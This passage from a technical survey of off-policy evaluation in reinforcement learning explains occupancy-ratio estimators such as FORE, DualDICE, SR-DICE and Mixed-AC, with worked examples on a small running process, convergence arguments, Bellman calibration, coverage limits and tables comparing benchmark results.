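| 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |

At the start, a quarter of the logged transitions lead to state 1 and three quarters to state 2, and the target policy takes action a in both. Mixing this distribution equally with the start pair (1,a) gives (1,a) a share of 0.625 and (2,a) a share of 0.375. Dividing by each pair's data share of 0.25 gives weights of 2.5 and 1.5. The second round is exact because action a leads to either state with equal probability. In other processes, k rounds reproduce the target policy's first k steps, and the starting weights still determine the remaining share γ^k of the occupancy.

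With continuous states, an analyst cannot compute Uw this way, because it depends on how densely the next pairs fall around each single point. Averages of Uw are easy to estimate, however. For any function h,

E_D[(Uw) h] = (1−γ) E[h(s0,a0)] + γ E_D[w(s,a) h(s',a')]

### Fitted occupancy-ratio evaluation

Fitted occupancy-ratio evaluation (FORE), which van der Laan and Kallus introduced in July 2026, uses these averages to refit the weights in each round. The candidate weights have the form w_h = e^h / E_D[e^h], so they are always positive and average 1. The function h comes from a chosen class, such as linear functions of some features.

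FORE picks the candidate closest to Uw in relative entropy, also called Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(u‖v) = E_D[u log(u/v)]

For weights that average 1, this is zero if u and v agree and positive otherwise. Setting u = Uw and v = w_h, and dropping the part that does not depend on h, leaves the loss for one round:

log E_D[e^h] − (1−γ) E[h(s0,a0)] − γ E_D[w(s,a) h(s',a')]

The first term is convex in h and the other two are linear, so with linear features each round is a convex minimization. The next pair appears only in a linear term, so using one sampled next state per transition causes no double-sampling bias. The analyst starts from w = 1, minimizes the loss, rescales the weights to average 1, and repeats with the same data. The calculation uses neither the rewards nor the logging policy's probabilities.

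Suppose the log in the running example contained only the pairs with action a, in equal shares. With a separate value of h for each, the first loss is

log((e^h1 + e^h2)/2) − 0.75 h1 − 0.25 h2

Its minimum gives weights of 1.5 and 0.5. These are the correct ratios of the occupancies, 0.75 and 0.25, to the data share of one half. The weighted mean reward is (1.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1)/2 = 0.25.

### Why the rounds converge

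Take any two sets of weights, u and v, and apply the update to both. Each result contains the same start distribution with share 1−γ, which contributes no divergence. The rest consists of the two weighted datasets after one step under the target policy. Passing two distributions through the same random step cannot increase the relative entropy between them, so

D(Uu‖Uv) ≤ γ D(u‖v)

With v = w*, every exact update reduces the divergence from the correct weights to at most γ times its previous value.

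The fit then replaces Uw with the nearest candidate, ŵ, which could in principle undo the progress. But if the class contains w* and the functions h form a convex set, relative entropy obeys a version of Pythagoras' theorem:

D(ŵ‖w*) ≤ D(Uw‖w*) − D(Uw‖ŵ)

The fit therefore never moves the weights further from w*, even if the class cannot represent Uw. If the class contains only an approximation to w*, the final divergence is at most a constant times the approximation error, divided by 1−γ.

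With n transitions and d linear features, van der Laan and Kallus bound the sampling part of the divergence by d/((1−γ)²n), up to constants and logarithmic factors. The error in the return is on the order of the square root of this bound, so it shrinks as 1/√n. The proof uses a slower convergence rate than that of the exact update. At that rate, it takes about 32 rounds at γ = 0.5 and about 1,840 at γ = 0.99 to make the error left over from the starting weights negligible at n = 10,000.

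The guarantee requires the data to cover the start pairs and the pairs that follow every logged pair under π, even logged pairs that the target policy never visits. The class of functions h must be convex and bounded, which excludes ordinary neural networks. The constants in the bound grow exponentially with the range of h. The guarantee also requires w* to be positive at almost every logged pair and close to zero on only a small share of the data.

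The running example violates the positivity condition, since w* is zero at the pairs with action b and e^h is never zero. At those pairs, the divergence of the starting weights from w* is infinite, and a fit with one free value per pair would push h towards minus infinity. Dropping the transitions with action b, as above, solves the problem. Any deterministic target policy needs the same treatment, because every logged action it would not take has weight zero. Knowing what to drop is harder when the log contains states that the target policy never reaches.

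### What each method assumes about its function classes

Unlike FORE, fitted Q evaluation (FQE) has a mismatch between its update and its fit. The Bellman update shrinks errors averaged over the state-action pairs the target policy visits, but the regression fits errors averaged over the data, which the update doesn't always shrink. Errors can therefore grow even if the function class contains Q^π (that is, even if it is realizable).

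A variant of the running example shows this. Raise γ to 0.9, and let the value functions be multiples θφ of a single feature φ, equal to 2 at (2,a) and 1 at the other three pairs. Choose the rewards so that Q^π = φ, which makes θ = 1 correct. All four pairs are in the data. One round of regression multiplies the error in θ by

γ E_D[φ P^πφ] / E_D[φ²] = 0.9 × 2.125/1.75 ≈ 1.09

The error doubles about every eight rounds. If the regression instead weights each transition by w*, each round multiplies the error by 0.9 × 2.175/2.35 ≈ 0.83, so the error shrinks toward zero.

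Analyses of FQE usually assume Bellman completeness, which rules out such growth. Enlarging a function class can break this property. For example, the class containing only Q^π is complete because the update leaves Q^π unchanged. Adding the zero function breaks completeness, because the update maps the zero function to the reward function, which the class does not contain.

The requirements compare as follows, in addition to coverage:

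| Method and aim | What the classes must contain |
|---|---|
| Minimax weight learning, for the return | w* among the weights and Q^π among the test functions or their averages |
| Minimax weight learning, for w* itself | w* among the weights and, up to a constant factor, Uw − w among the test functions for every candidate w |
| Fitted Q evaluation | Q^π and the Bellman update of every candidate |
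| FORE | w* among the weights |
| FQE with FORE weights | Q^π among the values and w* among the weights |

Minimax weight learning does not need completeness either when estimating only the return, so FORE's advantage over it is that FORE needs no assumption about Q^π. However, FORE needs positive weights, and the analyst has to find a class that contains the log of w*, which few people have any intuition about.

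Some assumption beyond a realizable value class is unavoidable. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, studied the case where every policy's value function is exactly linear in known features and the data cover all directions of the feature space. Ordinary regression would need only a moderate sample here, but they proved that evaluating a policy can require a number of samples that grows exponentially with the horizon, because errors multiply from one step to the next. The theorem applies to every method, even though solving the LSTDQ equation for θ directly could avoid the growth in the variant above.

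Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proved a similar result for data with bounded occupancy ratios. Even if the value class is realizable, any algorithm may need a number of samples at least proportional to the cube root of the number of states to find a near-optimal policy. The argument extends to evaluating a fixed policy and needs only three steps to apply. Since a process can have any number of states, no single sample size is enough for all processes. A related lower bound holds even when the data come from running an actual policy. FORE does not contradict these theorems because it uses a known class that contains w*, and a realizable value class does not provide that information.

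### Weighting fitted Q evaluation

Van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting*, generalized the repair in the variant. Their method keeps FQE's regressions but multiplies each squared error by an estimated occupancy ratio. The occupancy starts from the logged states and has its own discount factor β, which must lie between γ² and 1. One exact round shrinks errors to at most γ/√β times their size. A larger β shrinks errors faster but makes the weights more variable. Setting β = γ gives √γ, the factor that follows from applying the telescoping identity to q².

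Errors in the weights matter little if the value class can represent nearly all of the Bellman update, because the bound multiplies these errors by the part it cannot represent. Ordinary FQE is the special case with every weight equal to 1, and its mismatch with the target policy's visits does not shrink as the log grows.

The FORE paper tested this mechanism on processes built to break FQE. In one, adapted from a seven-state counterexample by Baird, a single state supplies about 5% of the data but 79% of the discounted visits. FQE multiplies errors by 2.10 per round, and weighting by the FORE ratio lowers the factor to 0.80. A second process has a continuous state and action with Gaussian noise. Its value and weight classes have three parameters each and contain Q^π and w* exactly. The root-mean-square errors in the value over 300 repetitions, with 10,000 transitions each, were:

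| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Minimax Q-function learning | 0.025 |
| FQE with FORE weights | 0.052 |
| Minimax weight learning | 0.319 |
| FORE weights applied to rewards | 0.428 |
| DualDICE | 0.543 |
| FQE without weights | about 41,800 |

FORE produced the most accurate weights, but minimax weight learning estimated the return more accurately, because only the imbalance on Q^π affects that estimate. The result also shows that FORE weights can be more useful inside a value method than for estimating the return directly. However, van der Laan and Kallus designed the rewards and function classes to satisfy the realizability conditions, and an analyst can't be sure these conditions hold in other problems.

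The improvement was much smaller in a less contrived test, a version of CartPole that restarts after each failure. With 25,000 transitions and γ = β = 0.98, FORE weights reduced FQE's mean absolute error from 6.000 to 5.148, or 14%. The 95% interval for the reduction was 0.611 to 1.087, and the weighted version did better on 44 of 50 datasets.

### Estimating weights by squared-error regression

An earlier method, FORC, also updates the ratio by regression, but with squared errors and a fixed number of steps (Huang, Chen and Jiang, 2023, *Reinforcement Learning in Low-Rank MDPs with Density Features*). It multiplies the previous state's weight by the action ratio and regresses the product on the next state. The fitted value is the average weight of the transitions that lead into that state.

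In the running example with evenly chosen actions, the state weights at the start are 2 and 0, and the action ratio is 2 for a and 0 for b, so their product is 4 at (1,a) and 0 elsewhere. Averaging over incoming transitions gives 2 for state 1 and 2/3 for state 2. These weights are relative to the distribution of next states in the log, which has shares of 1/4 and 3/4, so the occupancy after one step is correctly 1/2 and 1/2. Before the next step, the analyst must convert the weights to that step's data distribution. FORC therefore also estimates both distributions by maximum likelihood, which FORE does not need. It also relies on completeness for ratios, meaning that the class must contain the update of every candidate as well as the correct ratios.

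AVG-DICE, by Che and colleagues, replaces the repeated regressions with a single one. For each visit to a state at step t, it computes γ^t times the product of the action ratios up to that visit. The mean of these numbers over all visits to a state, multiplied by 1−γ and the average trajectory length, converges to the state's occupancy ratio. For continuous problems, a regression on the state estimates that mean. The method needs whole trajectories and the logging policy's probabilities.

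These cumulative products cause the curse of horizon. If every state has its own fitted value, the weighted average of any function of the state equals the step-wise importance sampling estimate on every dataset, so the two have the same variance. Any improvement must come from smoothing across similar states. Che and colleagues also estimate the return by multiplying each reward by the state weight alone, which is correct only if the reward does not depend on the action. In the running example, exact state weights of 1.5 and 0.5 would give 0.625 instead of the correct 0.25. Including the action ratio would fix this.

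Che and colleagues tested AVG-DICE on simulated control tasks, with 10 random seeds and 4,000 transitions in trajectories of 100 steps. The logging policies mixed the target policy with 30% random actions or doubled its variance. At γ = 0.95, AVG-DICE was the most accurate method on most tasks and about as good as the best on Hopper and CartPole. Its estimates also stabilized fastest. However, the researchers tuned it for this setting using its true error, while they used published settings for the competing ratio methods. On the Walker task, changing the discount factor without retuning made AVG-DICE less accurate than temporal-difference learning and SR-DICE, a ratio method that uses learned predictions of future states.

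### Correcting fitted weights with Bellman calibration

Fitted weights may rank pairs correctly but have the wrong sizes. In August 2026, van der Laan and Kallus proposed a correction that works for weights from any method. They call weights calibrated if, among all pairs with the same weight, the update Uw averages to that weight. Equivalently, the imbalance B(w, g(w)) is zero for every bounded function g of the weight, so the reward-free part of the telescoping identity holds for all these test functions.

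Their method, isotonic Bellman calibration, runs FORE on transformations of the fitted weights that never reverse their order. Each round has three steps:

1. Sort the logged pairs by fitted weight and group those with equal weights.
2. Move the current weighted data one step forward, mix in the starts, and divide the share that lands in each group by the group's share of the data.
3. If a group now has a lower value than the group below it, merge the two and recompute.

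Suppose a method in the running example has produced weights of 1.6 at (1,a), 1.2 at (2,a) and 0.6 at the pairs with action b. These weights give an estimated return of 0.6. Their ranking is correct, so two rounds change the weights to 3, 1 and 0, and the estimate to 0.25. If the method had ranked (2,a) above (1,a), step 3 would merge the two pairs, both would get a weight of 2, and the estimate would be 0.5. Because the weights w = 1 put all pairs in one group, they are already calibrated, and the correction leaves their estimate at 0.75.

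Van der Laan and Kallus bound the mean absolute error of the weights by the sum of two terms, divided by 1−γ. The first is the calibration error, which is the only term that calibration can remove. The second is the error that would remain after the best possible transformation of the weights.

They tested the correction on 12 combinations of dataset and target policy from D4RL, a collection of logs from simulated robots, and on CartPole with four logging policies. Each setting had 10 repetitions, and D4RL had two sample sizes, 10,000 and 50,000. The mean absolute errors in the return were:

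| Fitted weights | D4RL before | D4RL after | CartPole before | CartPole after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FORE with a neural network | 0.465 | 1.03 | 0.123 | 0.133 |
| DualDICE | 1.90 | 0.495 | 0.212 | 0.124 |
| Minimax weight learning | 0.685 | 0.579 | 0.183 | 0.127 |
| NeuralDICE (BestDICE's options) | 8.91 | 0.741 | 0.186 | 0.057 |

Calibration reduced the error, averaged over the four methods, from 2.99 to 0.71 on D4RL and from 0.176 to 0.110 on CartPole. On D4RL, the error fell in 11 of the 12 combinations, but one of them, an expert policy for the cheetah robot, accounts for almost three quarters of the reduction. Calibration made FORE's return estimates worse on both benchmarks, although it reduced the calibration error, and no calibrated method beat uncalibrated FORE on D4RL. Where a few large weights dominated the original estimate, calibration raised the error by 17% on average.

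The comparison cannot isolate the effect of calibration, because each calibrated estimate is the median of ten fits on overlapping parts of the data, whereas each uncalibrated estimate comes from one fit on all of it. Some of the improvement may come from combining ten fits.

*Error-Guided Bellman Calibration for Semi-Offline Value Estimation* (Morimura, 2026) addresses the corresponding limit on what calibration can correct in value functions. Grouping states by predicted value gives the same correction to all states with the same prediction, even if their errors differ. Morimura instead trains a model of the prediction error on a small sample collected with the target policy, and groups states by the estimated error. On a synthetic process, a customer-relations simulator and three D4RL tasks, this method improved the original predictions every time, including where ordinary calibration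 made them worse. However, it requires running the target policy, which the other methods avoid.

### When the data miss pairs that the target policy visits

Suppose the log in the running example has no transitions from (2,a). The occupancy ratio no longer exists, and FORE's loss has no minimum if h can take any value at (2,a). That pair still appears among the next pairs but never among the logged ones, so raising h there lowers the loss without limit. Restricting h to a smoother class of functions would give an answer, but that answer would depend on how the class extrapolates.

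Coverage-stopped FORE estimates a different quantity. It follows the target policy only until it first reaches a pair outside the data, and counts nothing from then on. In the example, the agent is still at (1,a) after t steps with probability 1/2^t. The covered occupancy is therefore

m = 0.5 × (1 + 0.25 + 0.25² + …) = 2/3

This is less than the full occupancy of (1,a), 0.75, because the agent can return to state 1 after leaving the data. The reward at (1,a) is 0, so the covered part of the return is 0. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the analyst can conclude only that the return, which comes entirely from the uncovered third, lies in [0, 1/3]. This interval contains the true value, 0.25. No method can narrow it without further assumptions, because (2,a) might lead back to state 1 with reward 0 or to itself forever with reward 1.

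In general, if rewards lie between r_min and r_max, the return is at least the covered part plus r_min(1−m) and at most the covered part plus r_max(1−m). The mean of the fitted weights estimates m, the fraction of the target policy's discounted time that the data cover.

Each round of computing the covered occupancy discards whatever lands outside the data. With continuous states, the analyst first has to decide where the data end. Van der Laan and Kallus train a classifier in every round to tell logged pairs from pairs that the update produces. The method caps any weight that the update would push above a chosen limit. The classifier must be able to represent the right boundary for every candidate set of weights, so the method again needs a condition similar to completeness.

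FORC limits the occupancy at every step to a fixed multiple of the data distribution and carries only the capped part forward. A higher cap discards less of the target policy's behavior but allows larger, noisier weights. *Occupancy-based Policy Gradient* (Huang and Jiang, 2024) uses the same capped occupancy to improve policies from data with poor coverage. Huang and Jiang found that a hard cap is insufficient for estimating how the occupancy changes with the policy, so they replaced it with a smooth one.

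Van der Laan and Kallus tested coverage-stopped FORE on a simulated process in which the data covered 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the contexts. The gap appeared either at the start or at a later state that the process revisits, and each setting had 30 repetitions. With 10,000 transitions and incomplete coverage, the median errors were:

| Method | Mean absolute error in the weights | Error in the covered return |
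|---|---|---|
| Coverage-stopped FORE | 0.032 | 0.0067 |
| Ordinary FORE, weights capped at 20 afterwards | 0.626 | 0.124 |
| Ordinary FORE | 1.154 | 0.315 |

At each sample size, coverage-stopped FORE had the lowest error in the weights in all 240 runs with incomplete coverage. With full coverage, its error was 0.054, close to ordinary FORE's 0.050. The other two methods do not try to estimate the covered return, so the comparison shows that rescaling or capping the weights afterwards is no substitute for discarding the uncovered part. The data could not determine the full return, so the comparison does not measure how close any of the three methods came to it.

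## How the estimators compare in independent tests

The inventors of an estimator usually run its first experiments, as they did for DualDICE, the regularizer study and the 2020 CartPole comparison. Tests by other people are a better guide, although many of these people were presenting rival methods. When a weight estimator fails in such a test, the main possible causes are missing data, saddle-point training that stops short of the solution, unsuitable function classes, and settings chosen without checking them against a true return.

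### A study of 33 methods

Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, compared 33 estimators in eight environments, from small graphs to the Atari driving game Enduro. They ran every experiment with 10 random seeds, estimated the true return from 10,000 runs of the target policy, and divided the squared error by the square of that return.

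The study left DualDICE for future work and instead tested its predecessor, the kernel method of Liu and colleagues for learning state weights. Three of the four researchers had proposed fitted Q evaluation (FQE), so the study is an independent test of the weight method but not of FQE, its main competitor.

No method won everywhere. The table gives the share of experiments in which a method's error was within 10% of the lowest:

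| Setting | State weights | FQE | Basic importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| All experiments | 19.0% | 23.7% | 6.3% |
| Tabular, short horizon, similar policies | 17.2% | 40.6% | 4.7% |
| Tabular, long horizon, similar policies | 29.2% | 50.0% | 0% |
| Tabular, long horizon, different policies, random outcomes | 41.7% | 31.2% | 25.0% |
| Function class too simple | 6.9% | 0% | 10.8% |
| Rich function class, good estimate of the logging policy | 0% | 8.3% | 0% |

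MAGIC, which blends FQE's values with corrections from trajectory weights, led overall at 30.0%. It does not use occupancy ratios, so its success provides little evidence about combining those ratios with a value function.

The weight methods did best when each state had its own table entry and the behavior and target policies differed. They were never near the top with rich function classes, which the study used for tasks such as those with image states. Voloshin and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of choosing a kernel for images, so the evidence here suggests that the function class limited the methods' performance. On Enduro, no value or weight method clearly beat the plain average of the logged returns.

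One pair of experiments tried to separate the effect of the horizon from that of the policies. In a small graph, the logging policy chose action 0 with probability 0.1, and each log contained 50 episodes. The relative squared errors were:

| Target's probability of action 0 | Steps | State weights | FQE | Basic importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 10 | 0.0016 | 0.0018 | 0.0006 |
| 0.125 | 100 | 0.0005 | 0.060 | 0.017 |
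| 0.9 | 10 | 0.014 | 0.66 | 1.0 |

The second and third rows have the same largest possible trajectory weight, about 3.5 billion. Since errors were mostly larger in the third row, the study concludes that differences between policies can matter at least as much as the horizon. But the largest weight is a poor measure of mismatch, since the second moment of the trajectory weight is about 2 in the second row and 1.2 billion in the third.

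FQE's large error in the last row probably comes from missing data. In this graph, the state records the step and, unless the environment adds random slips, the previous action. At a given step, the logging policy repeats action 0 in only 1% of episodes, so a log of 50 episodes lacks that state-action pair at about 60% of the steps. The target policy does so in 81% of episodes. FQE starts every value at zero and never updates the values of missing pairs. The weight method doesn't use values for missing pairs, and it rescales the weights of the pairs it has.

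### Accuracy and ranking

The DOPE benchmark, introduced in *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu, Norouzi and colleagues, 2021), tests how well estimators predict a policy's return and how well they pick the best of several policies, which is sometimes all an analyst needs. Each task has a log and 10 to 96 policies, and each policy's true return is estimated from at least 1,000 episodes. In one half of the benchmark, the logs come from complete training runs and cover the task well. The other half's logs include human demonstrations and random exploration, and its policies were trained separately, so they are more likely to visit state-action pairs missing from the log.

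The benchmark uses three measures. Absolute error is the difference between a policy's estimated and true returns. Rank correlation measures how closely the ranking of policies by estimated return matches their ranking by true return. Regret@k is the difference in true return between the best policy overall and the best of the k policies with the highest estimates.

These measures can disagree. Suppose three policies have returns of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Estimates of 1.2, 1.5 and 1.8 are all too high by 1 but rank the policies perfectly. Estimates of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.48 have a mean absolute error of only 0.19, but choosing the policy with the highest estimate would give a return 0.3 below the best available. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that a correct ranking may not be enough before deployment, because judging the cost and danger of a policy can require its actual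 return.

The benchmark's six baselines include FQE, importance sampling and a DICE method. The benchmark isn't an independent test of the DICE family, since Nachum, the first author of DualDICE, helped to build it. The later, independent tests of DualDICE described below evaluate only one target policy per task, so they measure its accuracy but not how well it ranks policies. A weight method has to fit new weights for every policy, and there is no particular reason for its training errors to cancel when an analyst compares two policies.

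### Weights from successor representations

In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Marginalized Importance Sampling*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2021) tested DualDICE and GradientDICE on harder tasks. They also proposed SR-DICE, which finds the weights without solving a saddle-point problem.

SR-DICE minimizes the same expression as DualDICE, ½E_D[x²] − E_{d^π}[x], but treats x as an invented reward instead of changing variables. The second average is then the normalized start value under that reward. Let x = φᵀα for a vector of features φ, and let ψ(s,a) be the expected discounted sum of φ when the target policy acts from (s,a) onwards. This ψ is called a successor representation. The value function for the reward φᵀα is ψᵀα, so the problem becomes

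minimize over α: ½E_D[(φᵀα)²] − (1−γ) E[ψ(s0,a0)]ᵀα

The objective is a convex quadratic in α, with the solution

α = E_D[φφᵀ]⁻¹ (1−γ) E[ψ(s0,a0)]

Training first uses a network to learn the features, then fits ψ by temporal-difference learning, and finally finds α by a simple minimization. All the difficulty shifts to learning ψ, a value function with several outputs.

An analyst could also use ψ directly, by regressing the logged rewards on φ and applying the resulting coefficients to ψ at the start. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that the two estimates of the return are identical, even if ψ is wrong. SR-DICE therefore offers no gain for estimating a single return, though it has the advantage of also producing weights.

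With the constant and the indicator of (1,a) as features in the running example, SR-DICE with the exact ψ gives weights of 3 at (1,a) and 1/3 at the other three pairs. No other weights linear in these features are closer to the weights 3, 0, 1 and 0 in mean squared error. The estimated return is 0.25, which is correct, whereas LSTDQ, minimax weight learning and DualDICE gave 0.3 with the same features. SR-DICE does better because it uses the exact ψ, which these features cannot represent. If ψ had to be linear in them too, SR-DICE would also return 0.3.

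The experiments used simulated robots with γ = 0.99 and 10 random seeds. In the easy setting, the log had 500,000 transitions and the logging policy was only slightly noisier than the target. SR-DICE beat both older DICE methods on every robot except the humanoid, where GradientDICE was about as good. But using the logging policy's return as the estimate often beat every estimator, so this setting is a weak test.

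In the hard setting, the log had 50,000 transitions and 20% of the actions were random. Temporal-difference learning of a value function was the most accurate method on every robot. The older DICE methods were unstable, especially DualDICE.

Saddle-point training is the most likely reason DualDICE and GradientDICE did poorly, because they also did poorly in another experiment where poor coverage can't be the cause. In that experiment, on the cheetah robot, the same deterministic policy served as both logging policy and target, so the log covered everything the target does. The correct weights were at most about 10, because the first step of a 1,000-step episode makes up 0.1% of the data and about 1% of the discounted time. Tuning may also have contributed, since each method kept the same settings on all robots.

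The researchers also tested the weights themselves by using one set to estimate returns for 1,000 randomly generated reward functions, since only the correct weights work for every reward function. SR-DICE was the most accurate of the three weight methods for over 80% of the reward functions, and for over 98% on the humanoid.

On Atari games, with a million logged steps and only three seeds, the older methods' errors often grew by many orders of magnitude. The value-based methods and SR-DICE were stable but biased, and on most games the logging policy's return was again closer to the target policy's true return than any estimate was. Fujimoto and colleagues write that their results, like those of Voloshin and colleagues and the DOPE benchmark, show that weight methods scale poorly to complex tasks. The results of Voloshin and colleagues support this only for the kernel method.

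### Adapting pretrained policies

*Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to choosing policies. The method starts from a model trained without rewards, which contains a family of policies indexed by a vector z. For a new task, it searches for the z with the highest estimated return, without further interaction with the environment.

The estimate needs an occupancy ratio for every candidate z, and fitting DualDICE anew each time would be too slow. The pretrained model makes this unnecessary. Let m(s0,a0,s,a) be the expected discounted number of visits to (s,a) from a start pair, divided by d^D(s,a). Then

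w*(s,a) = (1−γ) E[m(s0,a0,s,a)]

In the running example, the agent makes 1.5 discounted visits to (1,a) and 0.5 to (2,a). Dividing by 0.25 and multiplying by 0.5 gives the correct weights of 3 and 1. The model approximates m by an inner product of two learned vectors, one for the start pair and z, the other for (s,a). This product can be negative, so the method passes it through a positive function. It then rescales the weights to average 1 and clips them. It also penalizes weights far from 1 and values of z far from the initial guess.

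Asadulaev and colleagues report consistent gains over other pretrained models in tracking human motion, controlling simulated robots and reaching distant goals. These tests score the policies that the search finds, not the accuracy of the weights, and some of the improvement could come from the penalties.

### Mixed-AC: mixing one-step and two-step residuals

In *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (September 2026), Biswas, Li and Zhu used DualDICE, GenDICE and BestDICE as baselines. Their method, Mixed-AC, learns a state-value function v and resembles minimax Q-function learning (MQL).

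Let δ(s) be the expected one-step residual of v in state s when the target policy acts, and δ'(s) the expected value of δ at the next state. Looking two steps ahead gives the residual r + γr' + γ²v(s'') − v(s), whose mean is δ + γδ'. Mixed-AC combines the two with a weight α between 0 and 1:

(1−α)δ + α(δ + γδ') = δ + αγδ'

For the bad guess in the running example, with v equal to 4 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, the one-step residuals are −3 and 2. Their average at the next step is −0.5, so the two-step residuals are −3.25 and 1.75.

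The largest error in v is at most the largest mixed residual divided by (1−γ)(1+αγ). At γ = 0.9, this bound is 10 times the residual when α = 0 and 5.3 times when α = 1. But the mixed residual can be up to 1+αγ times as large as the residual at α = 0, which can cancel the improvement, and does so exactly when v is wrong by the same amount everywhere. The mixture can still help when the class of value functions does not contain the correct one, because it changes which approximation fits best. However, the two-step part adds noise by multiplying two action ratios, and the method needs the logging policy's probabilities or an estimate of them.

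"AC" stands for adaptive critic, meaning test functions learned from the data. These functions consist of features of the current state and predictions of the same features one and two steps later. The estimator trains the predictions on half of the episodes and uses the other half to fit v by making its weighted residuals small.

The tests used γ = 0.9 and 100 repetitions. Two tasks were synthetic, with about 2,000 transitions each. The other four came from MetaWorld, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, with about 5,000 transitions each. The mean squared errors of the return, without the factor 1−γ, were:

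| Task | Mixed-AC | DualDICE | GenDICE | BestDICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, state observed | 0.047 | 0.120 | 1.783 | 0.004 |
| Synthetic, state partly hidden | 0.0009 | 0.126 | 0.0025 | 0.0074 |
| Open a door | 0.115 | 0.641 | 0.125 | 0.436 |
| Open a drawer | 0.077 | 0.165 | 0.081 | 0.110 |
| Press a button | 0.0035 | 0.0122 | 0.0086 | 0.0153 |
| Turn a faucet | 0.159 | 0.826 | 0.324 | 0.693 |

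Mixed-AC had the lowest mean error on five of the six tasks, although its advantage over GenDICE on the door and drawer tasks was within the noise. DualDICE was worse than Mixed-AC on all six.

### Why DualDICE missed

DualDICE's errors on the robot tasks were systematic. On the door task, the standard error of its mean squared error was only 0.008, so nearly every run must have missed by about 0.8 (0.08 on the normalized scale). The estimates varied by only about 0.05 between runs, so sampling noise was a minor part of the error.

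Missing data are also unlikely to be the main cause, because GenDICE used the same log and had a fifth of the error. GenDICE and BestDICE allow an even cleaner comparison, because both used the same networks, optimizer and number of steps. They differed in which function was penalized and in whether training included the reward. GenDICE, which penalized the test function, did better on five tasks, although Yang and colleagues had found that penalizing the weights works better. On the remaining task, GenDICE's error was over 400 times BestDICE's. Both would find the correct weights with exact optimization and unrestricted functions, so the differences probably come from training and function classes.

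Biswas and colleagues found that some of DualDICE's estimated weights were negative, most often on the door task. BestDICE rules out negative weights, but its error on that task was still 0.436, so the negative weights look more like a symptom of poor training than the whole explanation for the error.

The function class matters for value methods too. Biswas and colleagues also measured the mean squared error of the predicted values at individual start states, where they could include FQE and a kernel version of MQL:

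| Task | Mixed-AC, one-step only | FQE | Kernel MQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, state observed | 0.144 | 0.018 | 0.119 |
| Synthetic, state partly hidden | 0.019 | 0.022 | 0.034 |
| Open a door | 0.084 | 0.695 | 1.221 |
| Open a drawer | 0.059 | 0.089 | 2.630 |
| Press a button | 0.003 | 0.011 | 0.139 |
| Turn a faucet | 0.144 | 1.957 | 8.177 |

Without its two-step part, Mixed-AC is a form of MQL with different features and test functions, so its large advantage over the kernel version on the robot tasks must come mostly from those choices. Predicted future features alone reduced its error by 24% on the drawer task, 83% on the button and 85% on the faucet, but made no difference on the door.

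The two-step residual contributed much less. On the door task, raising α from 0 to 1 lowered the squared bias from 0.046 to 0.038 and raised the variance from 0.038 to 0.046, so their sum barely changed. There was a clear benefit only on the faucet task, where the error fell from 0.144 to 0.119 at α = 0.25. On the fully observed synthetic task, the error rose from 0.144 to 0.833 at α = 1.

Estimated action ratios were another source of error. The logging policy on the robot tasks followed the target policy at least 20% of the time, so no exact one-step ratio could exceed 5. But with estimated logging probabilities and α = 0.5, the error on the door task was 204. Rescaling the ratios to average 1 reduced it to 0.24.

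### Choosing settings without a true return

The tuning favored Mixed-AC. Biswas and colleagues chose its settings from a grid of 2,520 combinations, using the true values in five pilot runs, which an analyst with only a log could not have done. FQE had 24 combinations and kernel MQL had 9. The paper lists only one configuration for each DICE method, so better settings might have helped DualDICE.

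The researchers also tried to choose α from the log alone. One rule picked the α with the smallest weighted residuals on held-out episodes. It found the best of the five candidates in 39% to 65% of runs, depending on the task. On the faucet task, its choices had a mean error of 0.222, compared with 0.116 for the best candidate in each run.

A second rule scored all candidates on the same one-step and two-step residuals and adjusted each for its noise. It found the best candidate in only 3% to 39% of runs, and its ranking was negatively correlated with the true ranking on four of the six tasks. On the fully observed synthetic task, its error was 0.819, compared with 0.148 for always using α = 0.
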